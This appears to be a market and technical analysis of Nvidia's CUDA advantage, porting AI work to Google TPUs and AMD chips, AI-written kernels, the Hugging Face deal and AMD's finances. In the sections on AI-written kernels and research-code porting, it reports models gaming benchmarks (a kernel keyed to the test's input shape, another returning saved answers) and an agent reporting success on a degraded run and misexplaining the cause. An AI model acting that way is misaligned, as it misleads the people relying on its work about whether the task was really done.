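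The two groups don't separate small buyers from large ones very well either, because Nvidia sorts customers by type of business. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (Estrada, 2026) describes the second group as "enterprise, industrial and NeoCloud customers". A neocloud is a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs, and some of the tenants are huge. CoreWeave, for instance, has signed large contracts with OpenAI and Meta, which employ plenty of engineers who could move a model to other chips.

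The split between hyperscalers and other buyers can change substantially when Nvidia reclassifies a single company. In the first version of the table, Nvidia put other buyers' revenue at $37.4 billion in the April 2026 quarter, half of data-centre revenue. A few months later, it moved one unnamed company to the hyperscale group because that company's business had changed. The move cut other buyers' revenue for the quarter by $5.2 billion and their share to 43%. The same company accounted for $8.4 billion in the January quarter.

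The hyperscalers' $60.1 billion includes many chips that Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent to outside customers. A hospital or start-up that rents 50 GPUs from Microsoft would face a very high cost per chip to port its software, and Microsoft has to buy the chips its tenants' software needs. CUDA can therefore keep a cloud company buying from Nvidia even if that company could easily move its own software to other chips.

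Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their hardware serves small users. If a quarter of what hyperscalers buy and half of what the others buy did so, CUDA would protect about $39 billion of the October quarter's data-centre sales, or 36%. If the fractions were a tenth and three tenths, the protected share would fall to 19%, and if they were a half and three quarters, it would rise to 61%. These fractions are guesses, but even the highest would leave about $42 billion a quarter that Nvidia has to win by other means.

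Small users can also grow large enough for switching to be worth the cost. In August, according to Estrada, Kress counted nearly 20 AI start-ups with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, up from 13 two quarters earlier. She said such start-ups build and run their products mainly on Nvidia's platform. If a company with $1 billion in revenue spends half of it on computing, a $20 million project to move its software to a rival's chips would cost 4% of its annual computing bill. If the rival were 10% cheaper, the project could pay for itself within months.

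### The view that performance and supply hold customers

Many people who follow Nvidia think software gets too much of the credit. Kerravala has long argued that Nvidia's advantage comes from the systems, software and supply chain built up around its chips. Blackwood notes that networking, memory capacity, power, cooling and the share of time a system is busy increasingly decide how much work a data centre does. A programmer who perfectly rewrote every kernel for a rival's chip would still need racks and networks as good as Nvidia's.

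The hyperscalers' spending supports this view. They have the lowest porting cost per chip, and Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, yet they spent $25 billion more with Nvidia in the October quarter than a year earlier. Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so it has already done the work needed to run them without CUDA. It still expanded its access to Nvidia's systems this autumn, and its engineers are working with Nvidia's on future designs, according to the announcement that TechPowerUp reprints.

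Nvidia's systems are also very fast. According to the same announcement, Nvidia won every test in the latest MLPerf training round. Companies choose whether to enter MLPerf, so the sweep doesn't prove that Nvidia beat every rival chip. MLPerf also measures the chip and its libraries together, so the results are little help in judging the software separately. Nvidia's performance lead comes partly from the engineers who tune cuBLAS.

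CUDA may help keep large customers in ways that the porting formula leaves out. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026* repeats Nvidia's claim that CUDA has kept A100 GPUs, first sold about six years earlier, fully used. If a $30,000 chip stays useful for six years instead of four, its cost per year falls from $7,500 to $5,000, and the saving per chip doesn't shrink as a customer buys more. In NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), managers also argued that CUDA suits hyperscalers that are moving older services to generative AI, because the same chips can run both. Chips built for narrower tasks are riskier to buy when models change quickly.

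But the A100s might be busy because computing is so scarce that almost any working accelerator gets used. The shortage makes it hard to test either view. If CUDA keeps small customers with Nvidia, they should stay even when rivals have chips to spare. For now, a small company that would gladly switch to AMD may find that larger buyers have already reserved AMD's next year of production.

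## How developers move AI work off CUDA

The $20 million porting cost in the last section is based on engineers doing the work by hand. Frameworks and compilers that handle chip-specific details have spared developers part of that work for years, and since 2025 AI models have begun to write the remaining kernels.

### Frameworks and serving programs

Because PyTorch picks the library, the same line of code can run on an Nvidia, AMD or Google chip. Google's own framework, JAX, also lets the same code run on different chips. This works as long as every operation in the model has a good kernel for the chip. If one is missing, the program stops with an error or, worse, runs that step on the server's ordinary processor and becomes very slow.

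Many companies write no model code. They download an open model and run it with a serving program such as vLLM or SGLang, which groups requests from many users and manages the memory each conversation uses. vLLM can now run a model's PyTorch code unchanged on Google's chips, called TPUs. LMSYS (2026), the group that created SGLang, lists Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, Gemma and Grok among the model families it serves on the latest TPUs.

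The company's own application only sends text to the serving program and gets text back, so it can stay the same when the chip changes. This makes serving a common open model the easiest AI work to move. The team still has to check the speed and the answers on the new machines, but it doesn't have to write any kernels. Nvidia doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from inference, so outsiders can't tell how much of its sales are for work that is this easy to move.

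### Compilers that generate kernels

Developers can write kernels in Triton, a language and compiler that OpenAI develops, instead of in C++. The programmer describes what should happen to one tile of a matrix, and the compiler decides how the threads divide the work and what to keep in shared memory. Many people use Triton without knowing it. PyTorch's torch.compile command merges several operations into one and generates a Triton kernel for them (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *KernelBench-Verified*). Triton can produce code for AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's, but the programmer still has to choose a tile size to suit each chip.

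XLA, Google's compiler, analyzes all of a model's operations at once, merges what it can, plans memory use and generates code for TPUs, GPUs or ordinary processors. JAX depends on it. With XLA, most models need no handwritten kernels, though they may run well below the chip's best speed. In *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), kernels that experts had tuned by hand for eight operations on a TPU were on average 2.4 times as fast as XLA's code.

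New models lose the most speed without custom kernels. In DeepSeek-V4's attention step, the model weighs the earlier parts of a text against each other. In one test, a custom TPU kernel cut the time for this step from 27.1 milliseconds to 3.4. A customer could run the model on a TPU without the kernel, but this step would take about eight times as long.

Mojo, a Python-like language from the start-up Modular, is designed to let programmers write fast kernels for GPUs from several makers. Developers have to rewrite existing CUDA kernels in Mojo, so it suits new code better than old code.

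### PyTorch on Google's TPUs

Google's TPU chips have long run JAX well and PyTorch badly. Companies interested in TPUs saw the software as a bottleneck, according to a December 2025 Reuters report.

PyTorch/XLA, the older link between PyTorch and Google's TPUs, recorded a program's operations and compiled them together before running them. If the size of the data changed, it compiled everything again, which could make a training step tens of times slower without any error message. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) at Google introduced its successor, *TorchTPU*, in April, and Google and Meta released the code in October. TorchTPU runs each operation as it arrives, as PyTorch does on a GPU. According to a summary on daily.dev, one of its modes also merges operations as the program runs, which raises speed by 50% to 100% or more, and developers can still compile a whole model through XLA.

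Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, adapted GPT-2, a small, old language model, to a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the same experiment on an Nvidia L4, a small data-centre GPU, and on one TPU with each version of the software.

| Hardware and software | Training time | Cost of one run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4, original code | 3.68 hours | $3.14 | 81.39% |
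| TPU v5e, PyTorch/XLA | 2.44 hours | $2.93 | 81.80% |
| TPU v5e, TorchTPU | 1.98 hours | $2.37 | 81.23% |

The chip was busy 11% of the time under PyTorch/XLA and 88% under TorchTPU. The two setups also used different versions of PyTorch, so TorchTPU may not account for the whole difference. Neither chip is recent, so the prices are weak evidence about Vera Rubin.

SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* points out that kernels remain specific to the TPU even with TorchTPU. A company with its own CUDA kernels still needs TPU versions of them.

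### Translating CUDA programs, and what the licence forbids

A company with years of CUDA code may prefer to translate it. The three best-known tools for AMD's GPUs do this at different layers.

| Tool | What it starts from | What it replaces | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIP, from AMD | CUDA source code, which a converter edits | CUDA's function names and libraries | Nvidia-specific instructions, and code that assumes groups of 32 threads |
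| SCALE, from the British company Spectral Compute | Unedited CUDA source code | Nvidia's compiler | Libraries that it doesn't cover yet |
| ZLUDA, an open-source project | The finished program, without its source | Nvidia's driver and libraries, by translating PTX | Anything it hasn't rebuilt, and possibly the licence |

HIP's converter, HIPify, mostly replaces CUDA names with HIP names, because AMD designed HIP to resemble CUDA. Intel offers a similar converter, SYCLomatic, which *UniPar* (2025) lists alongside HIPify. Code converted by these tools may still need new tile sizes before it runs fast.

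ZLUDA is the most ambitious tool, because its user needs neither a CUDA program's source code nor help from the program's author. AMD paid ZLUDA's developer, Andrzej Janik, for about two years and then stopped. He published ZLUDA's code in early 2024, took it down that summer at AMD's request, and started again from an older version with another backer.

Nvidia's licence for CUDA bars users from decompiling or disassembling the output of its tools to translate it for other companies' hardware. The clause was in the online licence by 2021 and drew wide attention in 2024, when programmers noticed it among the files CUDA installs. It concerns compiled output, such as PTX, so it appears to let a company convert or recompile source code it wrote. That would make HIP and SCALE fairly safe and ZLUDA risky. Nvidia isn't publicly known to have sued anyone over the clause, and no court has settled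 its scope.

The licence also lets developers use the CUDA toolkit only to develop programs for systems with Nvidia GPUs. A translation tool therefore has to supply its own versions of cuBLAS and the other libraries, which is a large part of the work.

AI models can translate source code too. *Kaizen* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, models trained for the task correctly translated CUDA kernels into OpenMP, an open standard that runs on several makers' chips, 79% of the time. For SYCL, another open standard, the best rate was 81.7%. A company would still have to find and repair the roughly one kernel in five that was translated incorrectly. Tools that let a model test its own translations do much better.

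### Kernels written by AI

An AI model can also use the plain PyTorch code to write a new kernel for whichever chip the customer has. This avoids the licence clause because it doesn't involve translating Nvidia's compiled output.

Most tests of this ability use KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks ranging from single operations to small networks. The model has to write a CUDA kernel that gives the same answer as the PyTorch code, but faster. In mid-2025, according to *CUDA-L1* (2025), even the best models did this on fewer than 20% of the tasks.

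Later scores rose quickly, partly because of flaws in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Stanford, found that KernelBench had been timing PyTorch with tensor cores switched off for 32-bit numbers. One line of code turns them on, so a kernel that did no more than that looked like a big improvement. Some kernels also passed without doing the required computation. For an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the test's input by its shape and returned it unchanged. The kernel passed because the test contained no negative numbers, and its measured speedup was 374-fold.

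Zhang and colleagues turned the tensor cores on and added hidden tests with other numbers. Kernels by GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models they tried in May 2026, fell from an average of 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88. GPT-5.5 still wrote a correct kernel for 98% of the tasks and beat PyTorch on 53%. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses tensor cores anyway, GPT-5.5's kernels for chains of operations averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed.

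Average speedups can also mislead. *LLM4LLM* (2026) collects results for specialised kernel-writing systems, including KernelBlaster, which has an ordinary mean speedup of 10.2 and a geometric mean of 2.6. A few huge gains on easy tasks pull up the ordinary mean. KernelBlaster also failed on 19% of the tasks.

The models in the test by Zhang and colleagues got five separate tries per task and never saw how fast their code ran. An engineer would measure a kernel, find the bottleneck and try again. AI agents, which can run programs and act on the results, now work the same way, and the feedback helps them a lot. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 kernel tasks for a TPU. Without feedback, it solved only 10, even with 100 attempts at each. When agents could compile, test and time their code, the best of five runs solved all 50, and the code ran on average 1.62 times as fast as XLA's output.

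Across the eight operations with expert kernels, these agents won four, tied one and lost three. They averaged 2.69 times XLA's speed, compared with 2.43 for the experts. The introduction to *MaxKernel* gives lower averages, 2.32 and 2.02, but a similar margin. The agents' worst loss was on one form of attention, where their kernel reached 1.42 times XLA's speed and the expert's reached 4.65.

AI agents do less well against libraries that a chipmaker has tuned for its own hardware. *KernelShift* (2026) tested this in November on Arm CPUs. The best agents produced code up to 2.7 times as fast as widely used open-source libraries. But the best agent reached only 0.70 times the speed of the vendor's kernels, and was faster on two of the six. If GPUs are similar, Nvidia's cuBLAS will be harder for agents to beat than the average open-source kernel.

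Meta has used such agents in its data centres, which contain chips from several makers. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports correct kernels for all 480 combinations of operation and chip that Meta tested, and speedups of 1.25 to 17 times on production work. Development time fell from weeks to hours. Filling gaps can matter more than raw speed, because one missing kernel used to force Meta to run part of a model on a different machine, which added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay.

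### Research code and large training runs

Sun and colleagues tested whether an agent could move whole projects, not just kernels, and their study is the best evidence so far on what remains hard. They took ten PyTorch research projects that had never run on TPUs and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to reproduce one experiment from each.

Eight of the ten projects produced results that matched the original code's or supported the same claim. The agent's work cost a median of $9.74 per project and took just under two hours, with human help needed an average of 2.4 times per project. These figures make the method look better than it is, because the projects were small enough for a chip with 16 gigabytes of memory, and Sun and colleagues chose them from a group without obvious obstacles.

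Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. Some of these 26 programs were just slow, but others changed the calculation. For example, one used out-of-date copies of the model's numbers, and another failed to reload its best saved version. The agent usually noticed when a program was too slow, but it didn't stop by itself when the results drifted. Only seven of the 148 projects that Sun and colleagues first collected came with tests written by their developers, so a researcher who moves new code also has to run the original on a GPU and compare the results.

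Even when porting is cheap, a project can cost more to run on the new chip. Nine projects completed a full run on the TPU, and four of those runs cost more than on the GPU, one of them 3.6 times as much.

Training across several chips can hide worse errors. Developers often cap the size of each adjustment to a model so that one odd batch of data can't change it too much. In one project, the GPU applied the cap once, to a batch of 32 examples. When the agent split the batch across four TPU chips, each chip capped the adjustment from its own eight examples before the chips averaged the results. The program finished normally and the agent reported success, but accuracy fell from 86.53% to 84.89%, below that of the older method the research had set out to improve. When asked for the cause, the agent blamed the TPU's number format, but the same code used that format on a single chip and matched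 the GPU's accuracy.

A large training run uses thousands of times as many chips, can't be repeated cheaply for comparison, and may take weeks to show that something is wrong. Some of the largest AI developers train on chips other than Nvidia's, but they have teams of specialists for it. No published experiment comes close to having an agent move a run of that size off CUDA by itself.

### Whether AI tools weaken CUDA or strengthen it

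Cheaper porting matters most to smaller buyers, who are the most locked into CUDA. In the last section's example, switching broke even at 4,000 chips. If agents cut the porting bill to a tenth, it would break even at 400. Cheaper porting also makes it easier to return to Nvidia, so customers could compare prices with every order, and Nvidia would have to win each one on cost per token.

The same tools can also help Nvidia, because they improve CUDA code. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), Luo, Li and colleagues had agents write three kernels for Nvidia's B200 that recent DeepSeek models need. In a contest's official scoring, one ran 1.71 times as fast as the kernel in FlashInfer, a library that specialists maintain. On the researchers' own machine, the other two ran 18 and 21 times as fast as FlashInfer's kernels. However, more than half of the tests behind the 21-times result used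 inputs so short that the kernel could correctly skip most of the calculation.

Nobody on the team wrote or edited any of the kernel code. The agents used about 1.9 billion tokens, which at an assumed $2 per million would cost $3,800, roughly as much as two days of an engineer's time. People still had to redirect the search when it stalled and catch false speedups. One early kernel seemed more than 1,000 times as fast as PyTorch because it was returning saved answers.

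AI can also bring new programs to CUDA. In *LLM-Based Porting of Optimized C++ to CUDA Through Deoptimization and Reoptimization*, Mukunoki, Mikasa and colleagues (2026) used language models to move twelve scientific programs from ordinary processors to Nvidia's GPUs. The gains varied a lot between programs.

AI models also write CUDA code better than code for its alternatives, because they were trained on public code and far more of it is in CUDA. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20% of the TPU tasks without feedback, but 91% of the KernelBench tasks in CUDA with only five attempts at each. Most of the TPU tasks were adapted from KernelBench, though the scoring rules differed. Huawei has the same problem with its Ascend chips, whose programming language hardly appears in public data. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026) describes an earlier system that raised the share of simple kernels a model could produce from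 57% to 86% by adding written expertise to the model's instructions. So the network effect that Katz and Shapiro described now works through training data as well as through engineers. It seems weaker through training data, since the agents on TPUs closed the gap once they could test their code.

Nvidia's prices depend on the rival chip's output as a fraction of Nvidia's. If AI doubles the speed of software on both chips, that fraction doesn't change. It rises only if AI helps the rival more, which seems likely to me on balance because the results on Arm processors suggest that agents gain most on software that experts have tuned least, and experts have done the most tuning for Nvidia's chips. The kernels for the B200 are a counterexample, but they were for new operations that Nvidia's specialists had barely had time to tune.

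### Nvidia's responses and the Hugging Face agreement

Nvidia has responded partly by copying what made the alternatives attractive. In late 2025 it added CUDA Tile, which lets programmers describe work on whole blocks of data, called tiles, as Triton does. It also gives away inference software, including TensorRT-LLM, which runs language models quickly on its GPUs, and Dynamo, which spreads requests across many machines and works with vLLM and SGLang. Customers who use these programs come to depend on another layer of software that Nvidia tunes first for its own chips.

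Nvidia has also released more than 500 open models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026). Fortune (2026) says Nvidia does this because strong open models give customers an alternative to the closed AI labs and keep more of the market on Nvidia's hardware.

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face. According to secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), Nvidia will pay shareholders about $11.9 billion in cash and spend up to $1 billion more in Nvidia shares to keep employees. The total of $12.9 billion is about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue of roughly $150 million, by Estrada's figures, and equals about 18 days of Nvidia's net profit. Some of the money will go to Nvidia's competitors, because AMD, Intel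 and Qualcomm invested in Hugging Face's latest funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026).

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and every make of chip, and that developers would not need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Nvidia could keep that promise and still gain an advantage, because Hugging Face also writes the Transformers and Accelerate libraries, which a great deal of research code uses. In the failed four-chip training run, the cap went wrong because an old version of Accelerate had no TPU-specific code for that step. In another of the tests by Sun and colleagues, old versions of both libraries found no CUDA device and put the model on the ordinary processor without warning. Even without blocking rival chips, Nvidia could make them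 harder to use if Hugging Face's engineers fixed such gaps a few months later than they otherwise would.

The US Justice Department has also been asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report summarised in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). On 4 December Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the turmoil in Nvidia's leadership had not stopped the plan.

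## AMD as a competitor

Cheaper porting threatens Nvidia only if customers have a good chip to move to. The main alternative on open sale comes from AMD, an American company that designs processors for PCs, servers and game consoles and, like Nvidia, has TSMC make them. Its AI accelerators are called Instinct. The newest, the MI455X, goes into Helios, AMD's first rack-scale system, which links 72 GPUs, as Nvidia's racks do.

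### The MI455X and Helios against Vera Rubin

Most of the figures below come from StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. The figure for the maximum power of AMD's chip comes from AMD (2026). The power figure for Nvidia's Rubin GPU comes from a table Tom's Hardware published before the launch, so it may be out of date. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

| Per GPU | AMD MI455X | Nvidia Rubin |
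|---|---|---|
| Fast memory | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Peak speed, four-bit numbers | 40.3 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
| Peak speed, 16-bit numbers | 5.0 petaflops | 4.0 petaflops |
| Link to GPUs in the same rack | 3.6 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Link to other racks | 2,400 Gbit/s | 1,600 Gbit/s |
| Link to the general-purpose processor | 0.26 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s, shared by two GPUs |
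| Maximum power | 2,500 W | about 1,800 W |
| First volume sales | July–September 2026 | August–October 2026 |

AMD's extra memory helps most with inference, because the GPUs have to hold both the model and a running record of every user's conversation. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of the Chinese model Kimi K3, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. That leaves 28.3 terabytes for conversations in a Helios rack, 58% more than the 17.9 terabytes left in a Vera Rubin rack.

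Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a GPU generates an answer, and the two chips' bandwidths are within 6% of each other. Arithmetic speed matters more for reading long prompts and for training. Large training runs also need fast links between racks. In AMD's simulation of a run on 8,000 GPUs, its extra network card made the job finish about 13% sooner. Nvidia's much faster link to the general-purpose processor helps when a program keeps moving data in and out of the server's ordinary memory.

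AMD's 15% lead in four-bit arithmetic is weak evidence that its chip is faster. Both companies store groups of four-bit numbers with a shared scaling factor, but Nvidia's format is more accurate because it uses a finer scale for each group of 16, while AMD's basic format uses a coarser one for each group of 32. AMD also told reporters that the MI455X has reached about 20 petaflops in practice, half of its peak, on a matrix shape that suits it. StorageReview lists AMD's chip at 2.4 times Rubin's speed in 32-bit arithmetic, but that figure is for ordinary circuits. For 32-bit matrix multiplication, Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* lists Rubin at 400 trillion calculations a second and AMD's chip at 315 trillion.

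Power could matter more than any of these differences, because many data centres can't get more electricity. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs. A Helios rack draws 225 to 245 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts would run at most 29,000 to 32,000 MI455Xs, even if none of the power went to cooling. In total, those chips would have 10–20% more memory than the Nvidia site, but 8–16% less peak arithmetic and 15–22% less memory bandwidth. The comparison isn't exact, since Nvidia's GPUs may run below full speed at such a site, but AMD's lead in arithmetic per chip probably disappears when power is limited.

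### What independent tests have found

In December 2024 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published the results of a five-month comparison of AMD's MI300X with Nvidia's H100 and H200 for training AI models. The MI300X had more memory and a higher advertised arithmetic speed, and it cost less to own. But AMD's public software had so many bugs that the testers needed special versions from AMD's engineers. Even with those versions, the MI300X reached less than half of its advertised 16-bit speed at matrix multiplication, compared with nearly three-quarters for the H100. SemiAnalysis blamed the software rather than the chip.

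Results for inference were more mixed. After six months of tests, *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (Chen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that whether AMD or Nvidia did better depended on the task. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) added full racks to the comparison in February 2026. According to a summary on SemiWiki, it showed Nvidia clearly ahead with the newest ways of serving models, which split the reading of prompts and the writing of answers between machines and spread the parts of a model known as experts across many GPUs.

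The results below are from SemiAnalysis's public dashboard, which estimates the cost per token for a hyperscaler that owns the hardware. They compare AMD's previous chip, the MI355X, with two products from Nvidia's previous generation, the B300 GPU and the GB300 NVL72, which is a rack of 72 similar GPUs.

| Model and speed for each user | Nvidia, per million tokens | AMD MI355X, per million tokens |
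|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5/M2.7, slow | $0.060 (GB300 NVL72) | $0.089 |
| MiniMax M2.5/M2.7, medium | $0.088 (GB300 NVL72) | $0.133 |
| MiniMax M2.5/M2.7, fast | $0.174 (GB300 NVL72) | $0.192 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 200 tokens a second | $1.410 (B300), $2.096 (GB300 NVL72) | cannot reach this speed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, agent work, 100 tokens a second | $0.001 (B300) | $0.003 |

In SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar*, AMD's chip costs about 50% more per token than Nvidia's rack at the two lower speeds and 10% more at the highest. The rack also served far more users at once, about 200 to AMD's 43 at the lowest speed. But the rack isn't always Nvidia's cheapest system. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, Nvidia's B300 runs DeepSeek V4 Pro for a third less than the rack.

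The last row comes from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs*, whose figures are so heavily rounded that AMD's cost could be anywhere from under twice to seven times Nvidia's. Costs on the same chips had fallen 40% for AMD and 56% for Nvidia since early October, so results like these can go out of date in weeks.

None of these tests covers the MI455X. In July, Burke noted in *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) that neither company's new rack had public production benchmarks from a third party. MLPerf doesn't settle the comparison either, because companies choose whether to enter it.

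AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) claims up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin, based on estimates for the model Kimi K2 Thinking with 32,000-token prompts and 8,000-token answers. According to StorageReview, AMD expects only 10–15% more tokens per GPU, so to reach 30% it must also be assuming that an hour on its GPU costs customers about 12–15% less.

If the claim were right and AMD could supply everyone, Nvidia would have to cut its prices a lot. To match AMD's cost per token, the total cost of a gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's hardware would have to fall from $60 billion to about $46 billion. The building and power would cost the same, so Nvidia's part would fall from $40 billion to $26 billion and its gross margin from about 72.5% to 58%.

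However, AMD can't supply everyone. Its planned deployments for 2027 total roughly 3 gigawatts, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Nvidia's sales forecast for about the same period is equivalent to about 18 gigawatts, at $40 billion a gigawatt.

### ROCm

ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, includes a compiler, a driver, libraries for matrix multiplication and communication between GPUs, and HIP, a near-copy of the CUDA language. AMD publishes the source code, so a customer can fix a bug without waiting for AMD. PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang all run on ROCm.

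AMD now releases a new version of its ROCm software every six weeks. In August it added ROCm.ai, a set of tools that lets AI coding agents find bottlenecks, rewrite kernels and test the results. AMD says ROCm.ai makes the same hardware 3.3 times as fast at inference, on average, as ROCm 7, and 2.4 times as fast at training. Gains that large also show how much of the hardware's speed the older software left unused. ROCm 10, released this autumn, starts large groups of GPUs faster and handles failures better during long runs.

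The MI455X is easier to program for than the MI300X, on which kernels tuned for Nvidia's H100 needed reworking. Like Nvidia's chips, the MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, and its 320 KB of shared memory per unit is enough for the 128-row tiles that suit an H100. SemiAnalysis calls its instruction set a clone of the one in Hopper, the H100's architecture. Programmers still have to tune kernels for the MI455X, but they can start from a design made for the H100.

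In 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese translation of AMD's November earnings call, the company's chief executive, Lisa Su, says one Anthropic engineer used Claude to get Anthropic's latest model running on an MI355X rack in a weekend. Anthropic has unusually good engineers and agents, so this is weak evidence that an ordinary company could do the same. StorageReview thinks businesses that want a system that works out of the box will stay with Nvidia for now.

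### How much AMD earns from accelerators

AMD reported record results for July to September 2026. The table compares them with Nvidia's results for the quarter that ended in October, using GAAP figures for both. AMD's figures come from *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026).

| Latest quarter | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.4bn | $115.8bn |
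| Data-centre revenue | $8.5bn | $107.6bn |
| Gross margin | 54% | 75% |
| Operating margin | 21% | 67% |
| Net margin | 18% | 56% |
| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | $17bn | $130bn |

AMD's adjusted gross margin, the figure it usually quotes, was 56%. The company expects about 55% this quarter, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*.

AMD's data-centre revenue includes its EPYC server processors, and AMD doesn't publish the split. Su said accelerator sales would overtake server processor sales for the first time this quarter, so in the September quarter they must have been less than half of the $8.5 billion, or under $4.3 billion. Nvidia's data-centre business, which also includes networking, was at least 25 times as large. AMD's server processor sales more than doubled over the year while its whole data-centre business grew 97%, so its accelerator sales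 grew more slowly than its processor sales.

If sales in AMD's other businesses stay at about $4.8 billion this quarter, its forecast implies data-centre sales of about $12.2 billion. By the same reasoning, accelerators would bring in more than half of that, but no more than about $7.9 billion unless server sales fall.

AMD forecasts that its revenue will grow by more than 80% in 2027. Its 2026 revenue should be about $52 billion, so that means at least $94 billion in 2027. AMD expects more than 80% of that to come from data centres, with server processor sales doubling and accelerator sales growing faster still.

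AMD's margin is lower than Nvidia's partly because its chips have more memory. The extra 144 gigabytes would cost AMD about $2,200 per chip at the price per gigabyte that Epoch AI estimated for the B200, and memory prices have risen since. AMD has also had to offer its largest customers extra incentives.

### Paying customers in shares

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators over several years, and AMD gave it a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price of one cent each. Meta got the same terms in February 2026.

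Meta receives the shares in instalments, the first when AMD has shipped it a gigawatt of GPUs and the rest as Meta's purchases grow to 6 gigawatts, according to AMD (2026). AMD's share price also has to reach set levels, the last of which is $600. Only the first gigawatt of Meta's order is binding, according to the filing carried by Boardroom Alpha.

At $600 a share, each warrant would be worth $96 billion. SemiAnalysis calls this a rebate of close to 105%, which implies that each customer would spend about $91 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. AMD has said only that each gigawatt will bring in "significant double digit billions of dollars". At $20 billion per gigawatt, the rebate would be 80%. Either way, a customer that got the full amount would have a far lower cost per token than any benchmark suggests, while customers without a warrant get no such discount.

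AMD's other shareholders pay for the rebate. AMD had 1.63 billion shares at the end of April (AMD, 2026), and the two warrants could add 320 million, cutting existing owners' stake by 16%. If AMD became worth $1.17 trillion, each share would be worth about $600 with the extra shares and $718 without them. Shareholders might accept that if AMD could never have become so valuable without OpenAI and Meta. But if it would have won much of their business anyway, it gave away a great deal.

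The warrants already affect reported profit. In the September quarter AMD recorded a $1.1 billion change in the value of what it owes customers under warrants. This was probably a loss, because net profit rose only 6% from the previous quarter while operating profit rose 42%. AMD paid no cash, and it excludes the item from its adjusted profit, which was $3.5 billion, compared with $2.4 billion under GAAP. The warrants still hurt shareholders, because each share will be entitled to a smaller part of future profit.

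AMD has delivered little of the 12 gigawatts so far. AMD (2025) expected the first gigawatt for OpenAI to start in the second half of 2026. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle all have their first Helios racks running, though 박 cites a Reuters report that Meta was still testing its early systems. On the estimates above, AMD's accelerator sales for the second half are at most about $12 billion. At $15 billion a gigawatt, AMD wouldn't deliver a full gigawatt this year even if every chip went to OpenAI.

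AMD has also invested in its customers. It bought $1 billion of Meta's shares in October and has committed $5 billion to Anthropic, which plans to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of Helios (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*). These are large sums for a company earning less than $10 billion a year.

### The price of a dollar of AMD's profit

Investors have been paying much more per dollar of earnings for AMD than for Nvidia. Boardroom Alpha put AMD's market value at $850 billion around June 2026, or about $520 a share. The table compares that with Nvidia's value of $3.34 trillion at the close on 4 December. AMD's price has moved since June, so the last column gives the AMD share price at which its earnings multiple would equal Nvidia's on 4 December.

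| Multiple | Nvidia, 4 December | AMD at $850bn | AMD share price that would match Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| P/S at the latest quarter's pace | 7.2 | 15.9 | $236 |
| P/E at the latest quarter's pace (GAAP) | 12.8 | 88 | $76 |
| Forward P/E for 2027 | 8.7 | about 35 | $130 |

AMD's forward P/E assumes 80% sales growth and the September quarter's adjusted net margin of 26%. The ratio makes AMD look cheaper than it would on Nvidia's measure, because AMD's adjusted profit does not deduct the cost of paying staff in shares, as Nvidia's now does. Even so, AMD's shares would have to fall by three-quarters from their June price to be as cheap as Nvidia's relative to next year's profit.

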